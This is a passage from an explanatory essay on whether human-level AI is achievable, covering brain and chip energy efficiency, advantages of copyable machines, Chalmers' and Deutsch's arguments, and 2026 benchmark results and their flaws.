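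In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes criticises the model of wires. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in the wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage would reduce the loss by a factor of about 500,000. To use it, engineers would need either billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Some of these devices have worked in laboratories, but Byrnes doubts they will reach commercial chips soon.

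*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* invited more criticism. One entrant calculated that a coaxial cable could lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's minimum of 10. Cannell replied that his model also fits coaxial cables if the steps are longer. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser wrote that he had started out very sympathetic to Cannell's view but had become "much more skeptical".

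Cannell answers that he was discussing only conventional computers, which discard information. A reversible computer would avoid much of the energy loss by never discarding information. For example, it could replace the numbers *a* and *b* with *a* and *a* + *b*, from which it can recover *b* by subtraction. Carlsmith interviewed Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratory, an expert on such machines, for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). Cannell doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical at room temperature.

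The critics seem right that the laws of physics allow machines far more efficient than brains, but Cannell may still be right about the machines people can build in the near future. If he is, human-level AI would be expensive to run but still possible, because a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. He calculates that if each human-level system needed 20 kilowatts, 5 terawatts would run 250 million of them. Five terawatts is more electricity than the world now generates, but a limited supply would restrict only how many systems could run at once, not how intelligent each could be.

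### Energy for one task

A machine can also use less energy than a person on a particular task, even if it would need far more to emulate a brain. Developers have published little about the energy their leading models use, so the following comparison is a rough estimate. If a person takes an hour to write a 1,000-word report from a set of notes, her brain uses 72,000 joules (20 watts × 3,600 seconds), and her whole body uses about 360,000.

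The machine is a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-R1, an open language model released in 2025. In an industry test that year, the rack generated about 200,000 tokens a second for many users at once, using about 0.65 joules per token. If the model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,300-token report, it uses about 7,000 joules, a tenth of the energy the person's brain uses. If the rack were less busy and generated tokens at a tenth of the test rate, the model would use about as much energy as the brain.

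This comparison includes the rack's electricity but not the energy used to cool it, make its chips, run the person's computer or farm her food. It also assumes that the reports are equally good. The most capable models of 2026 may use several times as much energy.

The comparison changes if it includes learning. DeepSeek reported that its base model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or about 3 gigawatt-hours if each chip and its share of the equipment used a kilowatt. A person's body uses about 26 megawatt-hours by the age of 30, less than a hundredth as much. But the developer has to train the model only once, whereas each new person uses another 26 megawatt-hours to reach 30.

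### Advantages that need no faster thinking

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a network link that carries 400 gigabits a second can copy it in 20 seconds. A human surgeon takes more than ten years to train, and so does her successor. A hospital with one good artificial surgeon could run a thousand copies once it had enough hardware, and could restore an earlier copy if one developed a fault.

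Identical copies of a system also make the same mistakes. If three doctors each misdiagnose 1 per cent of patients, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong in only 0.03 per cent of cases, so a hospital that follows the majority will make far fewer mistakes. Three copies of one system may all misdiagnose the same 1 per cent, in which case following the majority would not reduce errors.

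Copies of a neural network can share what they learn. Developers often train a network by running copies on many chips and giving each copy different examples. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and the chips average these changes and apply the result to every copy. After each step, every copy has learned from all the examples. People have to put what they know into words, and in 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in a wide range of languages. At that rate, it would take about 6,500 years to dictate a terabyte. A teacher doesn't need to describe every synapse to teach a skill, but her pupils have to rebuild the skill for themselves. Averaging has limits too, since copies that have trained separately for a long time may no longer combine well.

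Engineers can also edit a machine directly, whereas no surgeon can change a single belief in a patient. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that models edited by such methods often failed to adjust related facts. Even with complete access to the weights, engineers need to understand a network to edit it well.

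People can also add chips and memory to a computer that is already in use, whereas an adult's skull prevents the brain from getting larger. Whether the extra hardware makes the system more intelligent depends on the software.

### Whether faster or bigger means more intelligent

Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the term "singularity", similarly asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. Size alone is not enough either. Cannell reports that an elephant has about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a person, and that a long-finned pilot whale has nearly twice as many neurons as a person in the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning.

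Great speed can achieve much of what greater intelligence would. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The being would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project. At only a million times the project's speed, it would still finish in under three minutes.

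The project also had to build factories and enrich uranium, which faster thinking would not have speeded up in proportion. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time on a project, even infinitely fast thinkers could finish it only ten times faster. Faster thinking therefore speeds up mathematics and programming much more than work that has to wait for experiments.

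People need what Chalmers calls an extendible method to build a system that is more intelligent and not just faster. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot produce a genius by getting better at conceiving children. Emulation is not extendible either, but it might help indirectly, because researchers could experiment on an emulated brain, modify it or put many fast copies to work on AI. Chalmers thinks machine learning is more likely to be extendible, because people can usually improve the learning method or train for longer.

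The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get past the human level, and that more intelligent systems would probably invent better methods. Premise 4 requires only the small extension.

### Whether there is a ceiling near the human level

Some tasks have a ceiling. An adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess must have a ceiling too, but it is well above the human level, since even a phone can now beat the world champion. On other tasks, further improvement gets steadily harder. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, doubling the accuracy of the measurements adds only two days of useful forecasts. A more intelligent system might therefore do much better than people at some tasks and hardly better at others.

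McDermott wrote that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close. Evolution reached the human level only recently, and nothing suggests that it stopped there because better designs were impossible.

The human brain might instead be a local optimum. Chalmers considers this less likely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways. If each of 100 independent changes had an even chance of improving the brain, the chance that none would do so is about one in 10³⁰. But natural selection has had time to make many of the easy improvements, so the remaining changes probably have much worse odds. His stronger reply is that a designer who sees a promising design some way off can go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". And the brain is at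 best an optimum for an animal that has to be born and find food, so it may not be one for a machine.

People might also be unable to create intelligence beyond their own level, except at tasks that are easy to score. AlphaGo Zero, for example, plays Go better than its developers could. Progress might slow down where people have to judge the results themselves, although checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician can follow many proofs that she could never have discovered.

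Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be a more serious limit than any of these, although he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or AI systems will choose not to go further. As an example of diminishing returns, suppose people create a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, which creates one 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements would continue for ever but never add up to more than about 21 per cent. That would rule out superintelligence by this route, although the first system would still be more intelligent than its makers.

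### Deutsch's view of what people can explain

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems came up earlier, denies that a machine could understand anything that people cannot. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. He compares them to universal computers. Once a computer can run any program, a better one can add only speed and memory. He thinks the same is true of minds, and that people can use computers to make up for their limited speed and memory. Deutsch thinks human-level AI is possible, but that it would be a person like us, not a higher kind of mind.

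The comparison is weaker than it looks, because computer scientists have an exact definition of what a universal computer can compute, and nobody has one for what a universal explainer can explain. Some explanations may have so many interdependent parts that no person could grasp them. Deutsch would reply that people can write the parts down and study them one at a time, as they already do with long proofs.

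Even if he is right, speed and memory matter a great deal. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out any computation that a modern AI chip can, but at one operation a second, she would need about 30 million years to do what the chip does in a second.

Minds can also differ in their methods. Two programs might both be able to sort any list, but a simple one takes about *n*² steps for *n* items and a good one takes about *n* log₂ *n*. On the same computer, performing a billion steps a second, the simple program would need about 32 years to sort a billion items, and the good program would need about 30 seconds. A machine could similarly have better methods of finding explanations than people do, even if people could eventually understand everything it found.

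## What the AI systems of 2026 show

Brains, evolution and physics give only indirect evidence about what people can build. By 2026 companies had built systems that do much of the work people do at a desk, so researchers can also test the argument's conclusion directly by giving those systems human tasks.

### How companies build them

The leading systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 from its rival Anthropic, begin as neural networks that learn from human writing. Companies keep the details secret, but the general method is public. Developers split trillions of words into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjust the network's weights until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. This stage, called pretraining, reduces the quantity

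*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a predicted probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to the sum, and one with a predicted probability of 1 adds nothing. Knowing some medicine makes it easier to predict the next line of a case report, so the network acquires knowledge that nobody programmed into it.

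Developers then train the network on examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning. The network makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes the steps that led to a right answer more likely. The finished system can write pages of reasoning before it answers, and it can search the web and run programs.

Little of this comes from neuroscience. Early researchers took the idea of simple connected units from the brain, and reinforcement learning draws partly on animal psychology. But almost all these systems use a type of network called the transformer, which Google researchers designed in 2017 for machine translation. Nobody has a finished theory of why the method works so well. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says "we do not understand why we were successful" in an article by Erika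 Johnson for the university.

The success of these systems therefore can't support premise 2, that people can find out how the brain works or copy it, but it can support the conclusion without that premise. If trained networks don't reach human-level intelligence, other designs still might.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games first, and people were able to solve all of them. The test measures both whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only the players who finished that level.

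When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. Two later models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for Astra.

That figure comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model and passes on the model's moves. In the Standard harness, the model retains only what it writes in its notes. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores in both harnesses at each reasoning setting.

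| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI had already found that set-up affects scores, and its post *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the effect on Sol.

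The Standard harness is right for comparing models, but the Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a machine with a person, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

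The result also counts against the claim by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman that an algorithm cannot discover what is relevant to a goal unless its designers specified it. Astra had to discover the rules and the goals, and it kept track of them in a shorthand it made up as it played. Roli and his colleagues could reply that the games are tiny worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own test and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

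### Research mathematics and week-long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, each with an answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 per cent. The nearest thing to a human baseline is a 2025 event in which Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students 23 problems from the easier tiers. The average team solved 19 per cent in four and a half hours. Specialists with several weeks would have done much better.

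METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task a system can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve to the system's results. In a simple form the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity *h* is the system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

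By May 2026 METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the best systems well, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures roughly agree, since going from 214 minutes to 40 hours takes about three and a half doublings and the two models came out 13 months apart. But METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, so the human times are less certain than they were for short tasks.

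A system can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and β is 1. The system then completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 10 hours, but it reaches 99 per cent, the success rate a hospital or a bank would care more about, only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes.

### Where the systems fall short

Success rates are much lower on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the software that runs finished models.

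On these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, less than a tenth of the working week reported for METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap to a bias in how evaluators choose tasks. They need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than real work. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI and METR count success differently and OpenAI's staff may not give every task to their best model. But differences in counting alone can hardly explain so large a gap.

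METR's update found a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where success can be checked automatically, which probably explains some of this weakness.

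*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. There were only two cases, and the judges had their own answers to compare with. Leading conferences also reject most papers by human researchers. Still, the agents failed at the research rather than the programming, as METR's results would suggest.

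Robots have improved quickly from a low level. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on it, compared with 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for the previous version, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic has also shown Fable 5.2 controlling real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If the robot handled a part every ten seconds, it would make a mistake about every four minutes. These are also prepared tasks, and none of these results shows that a robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen or nurse a patient.

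### Whether the scores mislead

Landgrebe and Smith do not accept high scores as evidence of general intelligence. Besides their mathematical argument, they say the tests are unsound. One problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or answers. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions from a popular test and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 reproduced the exact wording 57 per cent of the time, which knowledge of the subject alone could not explain.

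Benchmarks can also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults for a system to repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

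Memorised answers raise the score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a system that hadn't memorised the answers might struggle to score much above 84 per cent however good it was. FrontierMath was also flawed, and Epoch's corrections in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, compared with more than 70 per cent on the older test. They acknowledge that the new tasks are longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop.

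Companies can raise a system's score without improving the system. On Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company enters 20 equally good versions, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 19 points above the versions' true level. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

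Landgrebe and Smith's criticism is strongest against public tests with fixed questions. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation does not publish the games it uses for scoring. This protection is imperfect, since the games pass through the companies' computers during testing and developers can practise on similar ones. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not show that a system lacks an ability.

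More generally, Majumdar argues that no program could reliably determine whether any given system is generally intelligent. Like the halting problem, this claim concerns a method that must never be wrong about any possible system. Evaluators only need to judge particular systems, and they can accept a small chance of error. If a system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than 1 per cent of tasks of that kind. Choosing tasks that represent the work people actually do is harder, and Naam's comparison suggests that evaluators have not yet managed it.

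### Intelligence borrowed from human writing

A critic could accept the scores but deny the machine credit for them, because its training text contains the work of millions of intelligent people and it may only recombine what they wrote. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier contest, partly supports this view. It concludes that the reasoning of leading systems was still limited to areas that their training knowledge covered.

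Current AI systems learn from far more text than a person needs. DeepSeek trained the base model for its R1 system on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, about 1/100,000 as many.

Some systems have learned without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had studied human games, so human examples were unnecessary in Go and may even have held the earlier version back. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported a program that taught itself to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, a task that requires a long series of steps. *ARC Prize 2025* describes networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining that did well on ARC's earlier picture puzzles. But people designed those puzzles,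 and Go and *Minecraft* are simulated worlds where a program can practise millions of times.

No system has become a capable general reasoner without learning from human writing. The closest is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without human solutions to imitate. Its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The experiment shows that a system can go beyond imitation, but it does not establish whether one can do without human writing, because the network had already been trained on human text.

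New discoveries are better evidence that AI systems do more than recombine what people have written, since nobody has written the answers down. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Other physicists will have to examine the solutions before they count for much. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 copies of the model checked the proof of Fermat's last theorem by computer in 30 hours. That is a large piece of work, but the ideas in the proof came from people.

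People also learn from others. A mathematician who had never met another person or read a book would not prove much, and nobody considers mathematicians less intelligent for having had teachers. An AI system that depends on human writing could therefore still be human-level. But the dependence makes these systems poor evidence that engineers could have produced intelligence without human culture, and it may slow progress in subjects where people have written little.

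### Whether human-level AI is already here

In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), all at the University of California, San Diego, argue that it does. They take general intelligence to mean competence across many fields, with some depth in each. In their view, it does not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either, and even human memory is unreliable. They argue that it does not require a body either, citing Stephen Hawking, who could barely move.

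Johnson's article describes a proposal for three levels of evidence that AI has reached human-level intelligence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, for which its proponents cite a 2025 Turing test where people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert work, such as a gold-medal score at an academic olympiad. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. The proponents conclude that current models meet the first two levels and that requiring the third would disqualify almost all humans.

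Their reasoning works if a machine's exam results mean what a person's do. Chalmers warned that they may not, and OpenAI's figures support his warning, since its agents are good at some parts of a research job and poor at others. Chen and colleagues also don't require AI to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so someone could agree with them about general intelligence and still think that human-level AI in that stricter sense doesn't exist yet. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to thezvi. In *AI #197*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

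Yann LeCun, whose early work on convolutional networks helped start the current era of AI, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That totals roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large model. He wants systems that learn from video to predict the effects of actions, and he has founded a company to build them. LeCun doesn't doubt that human-level AI is possible, only that the current method will achieve it. Fable's robot scores are some evidence against his view, although today's leading models learn from pictures as well as text.

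Gary Marcus, who argued in 2015 that the brain is a computer, also disputes that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has long held that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training and need to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Astra's success in unfamiliar games weakens the first claim, but the failures on real research tasks are close to what he predicted.

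None of the tests described here measures whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job over weeks and remember the lessons, which is one of the hardest human abilities. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it has to rely on notes and stored conversations. Astra's much lower scores in the Standard harness suggest that this kind of memory is still fragile, and a system that learned a game in an hour might still be unable to learn a job, even over a month.

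In April and May 2026, before Astra's release, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts. It defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.
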